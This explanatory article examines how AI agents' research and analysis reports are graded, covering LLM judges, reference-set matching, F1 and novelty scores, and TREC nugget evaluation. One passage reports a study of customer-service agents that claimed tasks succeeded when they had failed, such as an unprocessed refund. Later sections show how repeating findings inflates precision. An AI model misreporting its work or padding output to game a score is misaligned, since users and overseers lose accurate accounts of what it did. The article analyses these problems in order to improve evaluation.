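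The tool-use results are clearer evidence that the judge leaves material unchecked. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 10 of the 11 pairs in which the agent picked the wrong tool, a mistake that is visible in the tool call. It succeeded on only 20 of the 54 pairs in which the agent cited the wrong source or made a claim that no source supported. To catch these mistakes, the judge has to compare the claim with the retrieved text.

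The 14 judges also included other models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and Meta, but none newer than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Developers have since released stronger models, which appear to have no published REFLECT results, so the figures may understate what current judges can do. However, among the judges tested, more capable models were not consistently better at judging. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on reasoning errors, and the small GPT-5-mini beat both on report quality.

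*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), another test of judges on research reports, also concludes that more capable judges alone are unlikely to solve the problem. It used a language model to classify the wrong verdicts of three older judges. Gaps in knowledge and problems with sourcing made up over 30% of errors on English-language scientific reports, but under 10% on Chinese-language research reports. The main reason for missed errors may therefore depend on the subject, so a fix that works in one field may do little in another.

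Wang and colleagues also had judges rate individual steps or passages instead of whole traces or reports. With a rubric, GPT-5.4's accuracy on reasoning errors rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. On reports, their accuracy rose to 55.3% and 56.9%, respectively. Because the models were the same, an inability to recognise the errors can't be the only reason they scored lower on whole traces.

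Two effects could explain the gain. The judge has less text to search, and a single error weighs more in the score for one step than in the score for a whole trace. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. It also made the task easier than real grading, because the researchers knew which step they had edited. An evaluator who doesn't know where the error is has to judge every step, which takes more work and creates more chances for false alarms. Some errors are also easier to see in context, and judges were better at noticing that a report had drifted off topic when they read all of it.

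A judge may also take the agent's word for what it did. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) collected customer-service conversations in which an agent reported success although it had failed. For example, an agent might say it has processed a refund when the database shows no refund. Advani gave the conversations to five judges under several prompts, including one that told them to verify five specific criteria and another that supplied the full task specification.

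No combination scored above 0.65 on AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training, so the conversations contained usable clues. However, the classifier had learned from labelled examples, which the judges did not have.

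Advani attributes the failure to confident closing messages. Judges scored conversations with phrases that asserted success 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the agent had succeeded. But closing messages can't be the whole explanation, because the judges still did not get past 0.65 with a prompt that removed the closing message or with one that removed everything the agent had written. On a second benchmark without closing messages, the best judge reached 0.54, and the judges tended to take a long series of actions as a sign of success. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three others of similar age or older, so newer models may do better.

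In Ghafouri's last two rows, adding the agent's reasoning to the evidence did not improve the judges overall, and it lowered Δ for misreported values by 0.18. An agent that misreads a laboratory result may also write plausible reasoning about the wrong number. An evaluator could withhold the reasoning when checking facts, but the judges then couldn't find errors in it.

### Right flag, wrong reason

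Even when a judge flags a wrong claim, it may not have found the error. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. Each wrong answer cited a standard for a date after it was replaced, and was paired with a correct answer that cited the same standard for a date when it was still in force. A judge that is biased against old documents will flag both answers, while a judge that compares the dates will flag only the wrong one.

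In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B flagged 42 of the 48 wrong answers (88%) for the right reason. But it also flagged 43 of the 48 correct answers with the earlier date, because it objected to old standards regardless of the date. Adding two worked examples to the prompt cut those false alarms to 5.

The researchers also required each judge to give a reason, and counted an error as caught only if the reason was that a newer standard had replaced the cited one. When Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only the citation, it objected to all 24 wrong answers in the pilot but gave the right reason for only 11. When it had the texts of both standards, it gave the right reason whenever it flagged a wrong answer.

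The judge's reasons also mattered when the answers were correct. Even with both texts, Gemini objected to 22 of the 48 answers that cited the newer standard, though it never said that the standard was out of date. Counting every objection gives a false-alarm rate of 46%, while counting only objections about dates gives zero. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses a similar rule for open-ended findings. A second model reads the judge's explanation and gives credit only if the explanation identifies the planted error. A general remark that the other answer is more accurate doesn't count.

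The same study shows how a shortcut can stop a judge from using evidence it already has. The researchers gave judges the texts and a line from a record of which standards were still in force. They then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed 24 replaced standards as current. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts only | Texts and incomplete record | Same, with a warning that the record is incomplete |
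|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

All the judges did worse with the additional information, and most of their misses came without comment. A second random set of deletions gave the same pattern. The judges had reason to trust the record, since nothing suggested that it had gaps and a complete record made them almost perfect. But a judge that only repeats the record adds nothing to it. A judge that receives a summary of the support-ticket table could make the same mistake if the summary leaves out some network tickets.

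The warning helped, but it also raised GPT-5.5's false alarms from 0 to 8 on 48 standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 had the same number of false alarms when given the texts alone, so it seems to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing one against the other.

The reply format partly explains why the judges didn't report conflicts between the record and the texts. They had to choose a reason from a fixed list, which had no entry for such a conflict. When the researchers added one, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 errors, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none. So Gemini could detect many of the conflicts it had not reported before, but the other judges' failure to report them had some other cause. This was a small test that the researchers added after seeing their main results.

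### Errors with no place in the score

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a larger case of this problem in an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A judge passed or failed each conversation on three qualities: understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice and personalising the service. It could also write a note about a suspected bug. Human reviewers then read the full conversations and the agent's tool calls.

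In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problems. The automated system had caught two of them (22%, 95% confidence interval 6% to 55%). In an overlapping batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The release gate, an automatic check that can block the agent from going live, had caught none of them.

That zero doesn't measure how well the judge notices problems, because the release gate didn't use the quality scores. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule in the code.

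In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes, and 114 of them described problems with confirming an order or keeping track of the cart. None of its three categories fitted these problems, and it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice, the vaguest category. In one test scenario, a customer mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm an order that contains dairy. The judge had no category for safety, so it filed that case under brand voice too. Half of the 30 recurring problems that reviewers found across the study were in areas the score sheet did not cover.

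Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the defects but the system discarded the information. The evidence that the system discarded information is strong, but it is less certain that the judge often detected real defects. The judge wrote notes on 57% of the conversations, while two annotators who independently read a sample of 80 found defects in only 15 (19%) and 9 (11%) of them. The annotators' disagreements show that they missed some real defects, but the gap is large enough that many of the notes may have been false alarms. A keyword search sorted the notes by topic but did not check whether they were true.

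The researchers propose adding the missing categories and connecting them to the release gate. They expect this to help with defects the judge already describes, but not with those it can find only by comparing several turns of a conversation. They have not tested either prediction. With this connection, every false note would also block a conversation, so the judge's false-alarm rate would matter much more. The results come from one agent, and the test conversations deliberately included many difficult scenarios, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

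A judge can identify the key error in an answer and still score it too high. This happens in two of the example cases in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests judges on students' mathematical solutions. The human graders required certain steps, while the judge was lenient when the solution looked plausible or reached the right conclusion.

All three causes can affect long analytical reports, such as the cryptocurrency analyses that Eswaran and colleagues studied. Their judge received the retrieved material, so missing evidence was not the main problem. It gave five agents average scores between 7.25 and 9.58 out of 10 on the four qualities in its rubric, but its agreement with experts was only fair to moderate (weighted kappas from 0.35 to 0.42). The experts identified seven types of error, and the table shows how often a language model found each type in the agents' answers.

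| Type of error | Share of answers, lowest to highest agent |
|---|---|
| Missing risks or underlying mechanisms | 9.6%–16.7% |
| Partial answer or misread question | 10.1%–16.2% |
| Outdated information or no dates | 4.5%–17.2% |
| Unresolved conflict between sources | 5.6%–9.6% |
| Contradictory claims | 1.0%–3.5% |
| Facts listed without analysis | 0%–2.5% |
| Overconfident prediction | 0%–1.0% |

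The original rubric didn't clearly cover unresolved conflicts between sources. In one answer, an agent gave a token's record price as $0.195 without mentioning that another tool had returned $0.1812. The judge's "data consistency" score covered contradictions within the answer, which contained only one of the two prices.

The timeliness score did cover outdated information, but averaging hid the errors. The agent based on Qwen 235B had the highest rate of outdated information, 17.2%, yet it averaged 8.49 for timeliness, slightly above two agents with lower rates. If every outdated answer lost two points, that agent's average would fall by only 0.34. Differences in how generously the judge scored the other answers could easily cancel that out.

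Asking a judge about each type of error by name might help it find more of them, but the evidence reported for this approach is weak. The researchers report that their classifier agreed with human labels 93.45% of the time, but when errors are rare, a classifier can miss most of them and still have high raw agreement. In the data behind the table, the average error rate across the five agents and seven error types is about 6.8%. If the human-labelled sample had a similar mix and the researchers counted each type separately, a classifier that never reported an error would have agreed about 93% of the time. The error-detection rate for each type would show whether naming the errors helped the model find them.

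## How does matching findings against a reference set work?

Reference matching replaces one broad verdict on a report's quality with many narrow comparisons. The matcher, which can be a person, a program or a model, decides how closely each of the agent's findings in the support-ticket report agrees with each entry in the reference set. A formula then turns the results into a score, which depends heavily on what the reference set contains and which comparisons the formula counts.

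*InsightBench* (Sahu, Puri and colleagues, 2024) measured only recall and used a single model for the matching in its main results. In November 2025, Zhu and colleagues released InsightEval, with new references, two scoring models, a measure of precision and a separate score for findings that the annotators missed.

### Planting findings in a table

To know in advance what an agent ought to find, Sahu and colleagues made up the data. They copied the structure of business tables from the software company ServiceNow and generated 500 rows for each of 100 tables. In one table of support incidents, they made the time needed to resolve an incident grow with its opening date:

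resolution time = 1 + slope × (opening date − start date)

They filled many of the other columns at random from lists of plausible values and had GPT-4 write text such as the incident descriptions. Expert annotators then analysed each table through a chain of questions, each with code, a chart and a finding. This produced 475 references, just under five per table. Some describe a pattern, while others explain it, predict how it will develop or recommend a response.

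The agent receives the table and a goal, such as finding out why incidents are spread unevenly across categories. When the researchers replaced the goal with a generic request for interesting trends, their best agent's score fell from 0.60 to 0.40. The score measures agreement with what the annotators were looking for, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the analysis got worse. Without the goal, the agent may have found other true patterns that the annotators had no reason to write down.

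### Scoring by the best match

The matcher in InsightBench is Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Its prompt tells it to act as a high-school teacher grading a student. It receives one of the agent's findings and one reference, and rates their similarity from 1 to 10, where 10 means they are the same. It doesn't receive the table, so it can't check whether either statement is true, and a false finding that resembles the reference can still get a high rating.

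The published scores run from 0 to 1. An agent's finding that assets in the HR department cost $4,874 on average, compared with $1,967 elsewhere, scored 0.81 against a reference stating that asset costs were significantly higher in HR. A finding that only listed HR's 19 computers, 5 web servers and 4 other servers scored 0.18 against a reference describing a weak correlation between the number of users in HR and the high cost of its computers.

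Scores in the middle are harder to interpret, because a finding can be on the right topic and still reach the wrong conclusion. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues, 2026) used the same scoring method on government data, with 56 references from experts' published reports. GPT-4o then rated a sample of 280 matches from each of two agents on four aspects, from 1 to 5. Both agents did fairly well on topic, but less well on reaching the same conclusion. None of their findings scored 3 or more for giving the same numbers as the reference.

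To get from pairs to a grade, Sahu and colleagues take each reference, find the agent's finding that matches it best, and average those best scores. If G is the reference set, A is the list of the agent's findings and s(g, a) is the matcher's score for reference g and finding a, then:

finding recall = (1 / |G|) × Σ_g max_a s(g, a)

Here |G| is the number of references, and Σ_g adds up the results for all of them. The published formula has "argmax", which would return the best-matching finding instead of its score, but the description makes clear that "max" is intended. Because the scores are graded, this is a softer version of recall than the share of references covered, and a half-match earns half the credit.

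Scoring every pair takes many calls. With 12 findings and five references, the matcher makes 60 comparisons. The researchers tried a method with fewer calls, in which the model first picked the best match for each reference from the whole list of findings. On the first ten tables, this lowered the score of their GPT-4o agent from 0.57 to 0.43, and the model often picked the wrong finding. For a reference about rising resolution times, it picked a finding that listed average times by priority. The same agent had also reported that resolution times rose from 113 to 3,151 hours, which was a much better match.

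Taking the maximum also means that an extra finding can raise recall but never lower it, so an agent scored only on recall has no reason to leave out a doubtful claim. In *DataSage* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025), which kept recall-only scoring, agents generally scored higher when they went through more rounds of questions. That gain isn't necessarily an artefact of the scoring, because more rounds can also produce better coverage.

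Sahu and colleagues ran one test for false findings. They varied the slope in the table of support incidents from −0.1 to 0.9 and checked whether agents still reported that resolution times were increasing. If a score above 0.5 counts as reporting the increase, no agent reported it when the slope was below 0.1. The researchers concluded that their agent produced no false positives. The test covered only one possible false claim about one table and would not have caught any other mistake in the same reports.

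### What was wrong with the references

Twenty volunteers with basic data-science skills rated the clarity and relevance of InsightBench's content at about 4 out of 5 on average. But Zhu and colleagues found gaps when they ran an agent on a random sample of 50 items and examined the goals, questions and references. Some items had no goal or no table, and others had a question and an answer but no finding to match. Gaps like these may be why *CIPHER* (2026), which tests another data-analysis agent on the same 100 tasks, counts 428 references rather than 475.

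Other entries were present but faulty:

- Some goals were too vague to show which comparisons the agent should make.
- One question asked for a comparison across departments, although the table had no department column.
- One reference stated that there was too little data to identify trends in "Cost Reduction" goals, although the table had a category with that name.
- Two references for the same table both stated that most hardware incidents concerned printers.

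These faults affect the score in different ways. If two of five references are about printers, an agent could earn two-fifths of the available credit with one observation. If a reference wrongly reports a lack of data, an agent loses credit for doing the analysis correctly. The "Cost Reduction" case is less clear, because a category can exist and still have too few rows to show a trend.

### Building 1,000 new references

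Zhu and colleagues started from the 100 tables and used a language model, o3-mini, for much of the rewriting, with people checking each stage.

1. The model rewrote each goal to fit the table's columns. Reviewers checked that the goal was clear and achievable, and sent it back for revision if it wasn't.
2. Reviewers kept the sound questions from InsightBench, and the model wrote more until every table had ten. Each set had to include all four of the original types of question and two new ones, which assess the quality of the data and look for unexpected patterns.
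3. For each question, the model wrote a program, ran it on the table and turned the output into an answer. It then wrote a finding based on that answer. Reviewers removed wrong or misleading findings, and the process repeated until it produced no new ones after removing duplicates.
4. The model summarised the findings for each table, and reviewers checked the summary.

The result was ten references per table, or 1,000 in total. Domain experts judged 92% of the material acceptable on whether the findings were logical and served the goal, and 95% on whether they were consistent with each other. The new references also had less wording in common than those in InsightBench, averaging 0.053 on a standard measure of word overlap, compared with 0.156.

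Even so, some of the faults recurred. In the published example about support incidents, according to one reference, an employee named David Loo raised significantly more incidents than other callers, but according to two others, every caller raised exactly 125. These can't all be true, so an agent that reports only true findings can't fully match all three.

The other published example is the staff table with the two IT managers. Five of its ten references, numbers 5 to 9, describe the same gap between one manager's 76 direct reports and the other's 25. One of the five also wrongly states that 76 is "304% more" than 25, when it is 304% of 25, or 204% more. A measure of word overlap can miss repetition that is worded differently. Two tables are too few to tell how common such faults are in the other 98, but these faults got past both the automatic checks and the human reviewers.

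### Adding precision

Recall starts from the references and looks for the best finding. Precision starts from the agent's findings and looks for the best reference:

finding precision = (1 / |A|) × Σ_a max_g s(g, a)

F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. An agent with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.1 gets an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.5. So an agent can't get a high F1 by listing everything it can think of.

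Zhu and colleagues calculated the scores by averaging ratings from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also calculated a version with ROUGE-1, a simple program that measures how many words two texts share.

The support-ticket report shows what these formulas reward. Suppose the matcher gives the following scores:

| Reference | Printer pattern | Printer pattern, repeated | Employee with rising tickets | Network tickets slowest (false) | Friday tickets wait longest (true) |
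|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most hardware tickets concern printers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| One employee's tickets are rising | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One technician handles a third of tickets | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Urgent tickets cluster in one office | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The highest scores in the four rows are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, so recall is 2.1 / 4 = 0.525. The technician reference gets 0.3 because the agent also wrote about one person's tickets, even though it missed the pattern. The highest scores in the five columns are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, so precision is 3.0 / 5 = 0.60. F1 is 0.56.

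Small changes to the report have these effects:

| Change to the report | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.525 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Remove the false network finding | 0.525 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Remove the true Friday finding | 0.525 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Remove the repeated printer finding | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Repeat the printer finding three more times | 0.525 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Add ten more false findings, each scoring 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

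Ten more false findings lower precision and cut F1 from 0.56 to 0.41. Ten true findings that the annotators hadn't listed would cut F1 by the same amount, because the matcher only checks whether findings resemble those in the reference set. The agent's score would therefore rise as much if it removed its true Friday finding as if it removed its false network finding.

Repeating a finding can also raise F1. Adding any finding that scores above the current average raises precision, and a restatement of a well-matched finding nearly always scores above it. Repeating the printer pattern three more times raises F1 as much as deleting the report's only error.

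This matters in InsightEval because every agent had to submit 12 findings for each table. The fixed number stops agents from gaining recall by writing longer lists. But an agent with only eight good findings still has to submit four more, and its safest choice is to repeat earlier ones.

Zhu and colleagues give an example of this with the two IT managers. They report that the agent's 12 findings covered nine of the ten references and that three findings matched none. Those three were that the busier manager's staff worked in 23 locations and the other's in 12, that about 2% of IT employees had no manager on record, and that both managers supervised staff spread over many sites. The other nine were all about how many people each manager had, so the three findings that added something different did not count toward precision.

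### Using each finding only once

One-to-one matching is one way to avoid rewarding repetition. The evaluator sets a threshold, such as 0.5, and ignores any pair of finding and reference that scores lower. The evaluator then selects as many of the remaining pairs as possible without using any finding or reference twice. Recall is the number of selected pairs divided by the number of references, and precision is the number of selected pairs divided by the number of findings.

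In the support-ticket report, one of the two printer findings matches the printer reference, and the other stays unmatched because that reference is already used. The employee finding matches its own reference. With two pairs, recall is 2/4 = 0.5, precision is 2/5 = 0.4 and F1 is 0.44. Removing the repeated finding now raises precision to 0.5, whereas previously it lowered precision. Adding three more repeats to the original five findings cuts precision to 0.25.

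Scores are also easier to explain when each reference counts as either retrieved or not. With graded scores, an average of 0.525 could mean that the agent fully covered about half of the references or that it half-covered all of them. Partly for this reason, *CIPHER* drops the graded scores for InsightBench and reports the share of references that the agent retrieved, where one percentage point is about 4.3 findings. This share still measures only recall.

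With a threshold, a small change in the matcher's ratings can make a large difference to the score, because a pair rated 0.49 gets no credit and one rated 0.51 gets full credit. One-to-one matching can also penalise an agent for how it divides up its text. If the agent puts the printer pattern and the employee's rising tickets into one sentence, that sentence can match only one reference.

One-to-one matching also works badly when references repeat each other. For the IT managers, an agent could write one finding about the difference between the two managers and another about IT having more staff per manager than other departments. Under best-match scoring, those two findings could match nine of the ten references. Under one-to-one matching, they would match only two, for a recall of 0.2, while the agent that repeated itself nine times could still match nine. An evaluator therefore has to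 remove duplicates from the reference set before using one-to-one matching, or the method will reward repetition instead of preventing it.

Neither version gives credit for the Friday finding, because nothing in the reference set matches it.

### The novelty score

Zhu and colleagues added a second check for findings like this one. If a finding's best match scores above 5 out of 10, it counts as correct. Each remaining finding goes to three language models, which receive the goal, a description of the table's columns and earlier findings, and reason step by step before voting. If at least two of the three judge the finding correct, it counts as potentially novel. With M findings that passed the first check, N that failed it and C that won the vote:

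novelty score = (M + C) / (M + N)

For comparison, the researchers also report the score without C, which they call the original novelty score.

In the support-ticket report, three of the five findings pass the first check, so the original score is 60%. If the vote accepts the Friday finding and rejects the network finding, the score rises to 80%, which is the true share of correct findings. But the column description doesn't include how long Friday's tickets waited or how quickly network tickets closed, so the three judges have to go by how plausible each claim sounds, and both sound plausible. If they accept both, the report scores 100% even though the network finding is wrong. In the earlier experiments by Kumar and colleagues, judges without the source did only slightly better than guessing, so there is little reason to expect a reliable vote here.

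The name "novelty" is also misleading, because findings that match the reference set count towards the score. An agent can therefore get 100% without reporting anything new. The score is closer to a second measure of precision that allows for gaps in the reference set.

The vote changed the scores only a little. The highest new score was 76.2%, for an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the hardest tables, that agent's score rose from 59.1% to 65.9%, so the vote accepted about one in six of the findings that had failed the first check. On the easiest tables, it accepted none. This could be because the judges were strict or because there were few true findings to recover, and we can't tell which from the scores.

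Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025) used the same measures on images of tumours in *MedInsightBench*, a later benchmark with 3,933 references for 332 cancer cases. They found that the automatic novelty scores were generally higher than human ratings but ranked the systems in the same order. They also warn that differences in wording can inflate novelty. If the matcher fails to recognise a paraphrase of a reference, the finding goes to the vote, where it can pass as new.

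### How the agents scored

Zhu and colleagues tested ten setups. Some were language models given a description of the data table in words, and others were agents that could read the data table or run code. Agent Poirot, which Sahu and colleagues built for InsightBench, asks questions about a data table, writes code to answer them and then asks follow-up questions. The results table shows seven of the ten setups, with ratings averaged across the two scoring models.

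| System | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Poirot (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 0.552 | 0.626 | 0.587 |
| Agent Poirot (GPT-4o) | 0.529 | 0.549 | 0.539 |
| Agent Poirot (DeepSeek-V3) | 0.498 | 0.545 | 0.521 |
| DeepResearchAgent (GPT-4o) | 0.502 | 0.520 | 0.511 |
| Pandas Agent (GPT-4o) | 0.497 | 0.513 | 0.505 |
| ReAct (GPT-4o) | 0.398 | 0.407 | 0.402 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without an agent | 0.327 | 0.349 | 0.338 |

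The best agents do much better than the models on their own, which is consistent with the agents' ability to compute things from the data. All the models are much weaker than current ones, so the absolute scores are weak evidence of what agents can do now.

Ranking the ten systems by F1, which adds precision, instead of by recall alone swapped only one pair, DeepResearchAgent and Agent Poirot with DeepSeek-V3. The choice of matcher mattered more. With ROUGE-1, Pandas Agent had the highest F1, at 0.307, and Agent Poirot with Claude fell to 0.265. Scores also differ between papers for this reason. Agent Poirot with GPT-4o scored 0.60 on InsightBench with Llama 3 as the matcher, but 0.33 when Liu and colleagues ran it with a different scoring setup. *DataSTORM* (2026) reports that its own agent led Agent Poirot in recall by 14.8% with GPT-4o as the matcher and by 19.4% with Qwen3-30B.

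Precision can still show something that an overall ranking hides. On tables that combine asset and user records, Agent Poirot with Claude had a precision of 0.727 but a recall of only 0.485. Most of what it wrote was close to a reference, but it missed much of the reference set. From the recall score alone, a developer couldn't tell this agent from one that covered just as much and filled the rest of its report with irrelevant claims.

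Precision was higher than recall for every system. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that agents stick to findings they are confident about and explore too little, although they acknowledge that many of the high-scoring findings may be duplicates. Duplicates alone could explain much of the gap, because repeating a high-scoring finding raises precision without changing recall. The published scores don't show how much of the gap comes from caution and how much from repetition. One-to-one matching would help separate the two, at least on tables whose references don't repeat each other.

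*MedInsightBench* reports the same pattern and also attributes it to caution. It describes precision as a measure of whether findings are "factually grounded", but comparing findings with references can't establish that, since the Friday finding is factually grounded and still scores 0.2.

### Does F1 agree with experts?

Zhu and colleagues had ten human experts score the agents' findings on a sample of 30 items. They compared the experts' scores with recall, which InsightBench used, and with F1. For every agent, F1 was higher than recall and closer to the experts' score. They conclude that F1 better reflects how good an agent is at finding insights.

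The result is weaker than it looks. F1 always lies between recall and precision, and precision was higher than recall for every agent, so F1 had to be higher than recall. If the experts were more generous than the recall score, almost any slightly higher measure would have been closer to their judgments, even one that just added 0.01 to every recall score and measured nothing new.

The differences between F1 and recall are also small. On the full benchmark, F1 was higher by less than 0.012 for eight of the ten systems. The largest difference was 0.035, for Agent Poirot with Claude.

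An evaluator usually needs to know whether F1 ranks agents correctly. Among ten agents, F1 and recall order only one of the 45 pairs differently, and the two agents in that pair are close on both measures, so a sample of 30 items is unlikely to show which measure ranks them better. A more informative test would give experts pairs of reports with the same recall, one with more false or repeated findings than the other. Experts would presumably mark down both faults, whereas false findings would lower F1 but repeated ones would raise it.

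*MedInsightBench* reports that F1 correlates more strongly with human scores than recall does. Correlation is better evidence because adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. The paper's explanation is that recall tends to overestimate performance, but this doesn't fit its main results. When language models did the matching, every system scored higher on F1 than on recall, so if recall overestimated performance, F1 overestimated it more.

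## How reliable is the model that does the matching?

Reference matching still relies on a language model as the judge in both InsightBench and InsightEval, so every recall and precision score depends on how well that model compares two statements. Comparing two texts is usually easier than checking a claim against the ticket table, but the model can still make mistakes, and in some cases people would disagree about the right answer.

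### What the matcher has to decide

Four kinds of case cause most of the difficulty. The examples below are variations on the support-ticket report.

| Case | Agent's finding | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Partial match | Most hardware tickets concern printers | Most hardware tickets concern printers, and most of those come from one office |
| Different numbers | One technician handles 30% of tickets | One technician handles a third of all tickets |
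| One finding, two references | The technician who handles a third of all tickets works in the office where urgent tickets cluster | (1) One technician handles a third of all tickets; (2) urgent tickets cluster in one office |
| More specific than the reference | One employee's tickets rose from 4 in January to 19 in June | One employee's tickets are rising |

A graded score can give the partial match half credit, but a yes-or-no matcher has to accept or reject it. The difference between 30% and a third could count as rounding or as a mistake, depending on the evaluator's tolerance. The combined finding earns credit for both references under best-match scoring but only one under one-to-one matching. The last case is the trickiest because the finding contains everything in the reference but adds two figures that the reference can't confirm. If the real figures were 4 and 9, a matcher without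 the table would probably still accept the finding.

Evaluators can write rules for such cases. *GRID* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that turn cybersecurity articles into lists of short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "this group uses that malware". Its judge may match a general statement with a more specific one if both refer to the same fact in the article. It may also combine several of a system's statements to cover one reference, as long as the subject stays the same. It must not use outside knowledge to justify a match. Rules like these make verdicts more consistent, although another evaluator could reasonably choose stricter ones.

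### How nugget evaluation works

Researchers in information retrieval have studied this kind of matching the longest. Evaluators have scored answers by their "nuggets", the individual facts a complete answer should contain, since a 2003 question-answering task at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). TREC is a yearly series of shared tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

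In 2025, one of these tests covered retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a document collection and writes an answer from what it finds. The questions were two or three sentences long and had several parts. One asked about the effects of sport on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business. Answers could run to 400 words. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe how they scored them:

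1. Several language models read the relevant documents and propose nuggets. GPT-4.1 merges the proposals and removes duplicates.
2. The system labels each nugget "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is useful but not essential.
3. In the more manual versions, NIST's assessors then rewrite unclear nuggets, split complex ones and correct the labels.
4. A person or GPT-4.1 compares each answer with the list and marks every nugget as having full, partial or no support in the answer. This step is the matching.
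5. A person or GPT-4.1 also links each nugget to one part of the question, such as athletes' pay.

The main measure, the strict vital score, is a form of finding recall that ignores okay nuggets and gives no credit for partial support:

strict vital score = vital nuggets with full support / all vital nuggets

A second measure, coverage, is the share of the question's parts for which the answer fully supports at least one nugget. In the published example about sport, three of the five nuggets shown are vital. The answer fully supports the one about unequal pay and partly supports those about national pride and business interests, so the strict vital score on these nuggets is 1/3. Half credit for partial support would double it to 2/3, so the choice of how to score partial matches can matter as much as the quality of the answer. Coverage is 2/4, because the answer also fully supports an "okay"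 nugget about community identity.

A nugget can also be a question with a list of acceptable answers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DoGMaTiQ*, recommend this form partly because it settles some of the matcher's decisions in advance. If one document gives the height of the Statue of Liberty as 305 feet and another as 93 metres, the evaluator can list both as answers to one question, whereas two separate statements would count the same fact twice. The evaluator can also specify whether a response must give all the listed answers or just one.

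### Do automatic and human scores rank systems alike?

Upadhyay and colleagues scored 20 systems with people doing the matching, then compared those scores with more automated versions. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's τ. Leaving ties aside, it is:

τ = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. The table shows the values for the 20 systems, calculated from the rounded scores the organisers published and adjusted for ties.

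| Compared with human matching | τ for the strict vital score | τ for coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 does the matching, with the same human-edited nuggets | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Models do everything, including choosing documents and writing nuggets | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Coverage agrees better when models do more of the work, but this could easily be chance, because the two values differ by only seven reversed pairs out of 190. Even the human version started from nuggets that models had proposed, so all these values may be somewhat higher than they would be with nuggets written from scratch.

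The scores agree much less closely than the rankings. When GPT-4.1 replaced people as the matcher, with the same nuggets, every system's strict vital score rose, and the average went from 0.25 to 0.34. GPT-4.1 evidently marked nuggets as fully supported more readily than people did. The increase also varied by system. One gained 3 percentage points, while another gained 16 and moved from sixth place to third.

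τ can also be high when the human and automatic rankings disagree about the order of the best systems. The fully automated version placed all ten systems that people ranked highest on the strict vital score above the other ten, which alone gave agreement on 100 of the 190 pairs. Among the top ten, τ was only about 0.66. Li and colleagues cite a larger example from an analysis by Clarke and Dietz, in which τ between manual and automatic assessment fell from 0.89 across 75 systems to 0.51 for the top 20. Developers usually compare a new agent with close competitors, so τ among the top systems is more relevant to them.

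Agreement was weaker in another TREC test from the same year, in which systems wrote reports from news articles in four languages. People wrote the nuggets, as questions with answers, without help from a model. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) compares human scores with those from Auto-ARGUE, a program that used Llama 3 70B as the judge. τ was 0.549 for the share of nuggets covered and 0.663 for the share of sentences that their citations supported.

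Auto-ARGUE also gave far higher nugget scores than people did. For the system that people ranked first, it put nugget coverage at 49.8%, compared with 22.7% from people. Some of this gap may come from checking citations rather than matching nuggets, because a nugget counted as covered only if the cited document also supported the sentence. People had checked 17,071 of the 25,032 citations, and GPT-5 mini judged the rest. GPT-5 mini was so strict that the resulting nugget scores ranked the systems almost exactly as if every citation people hadn't checked had failed. Some of the scores labelled "human" were therefore probably too low.

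### How often is a single match wrong?

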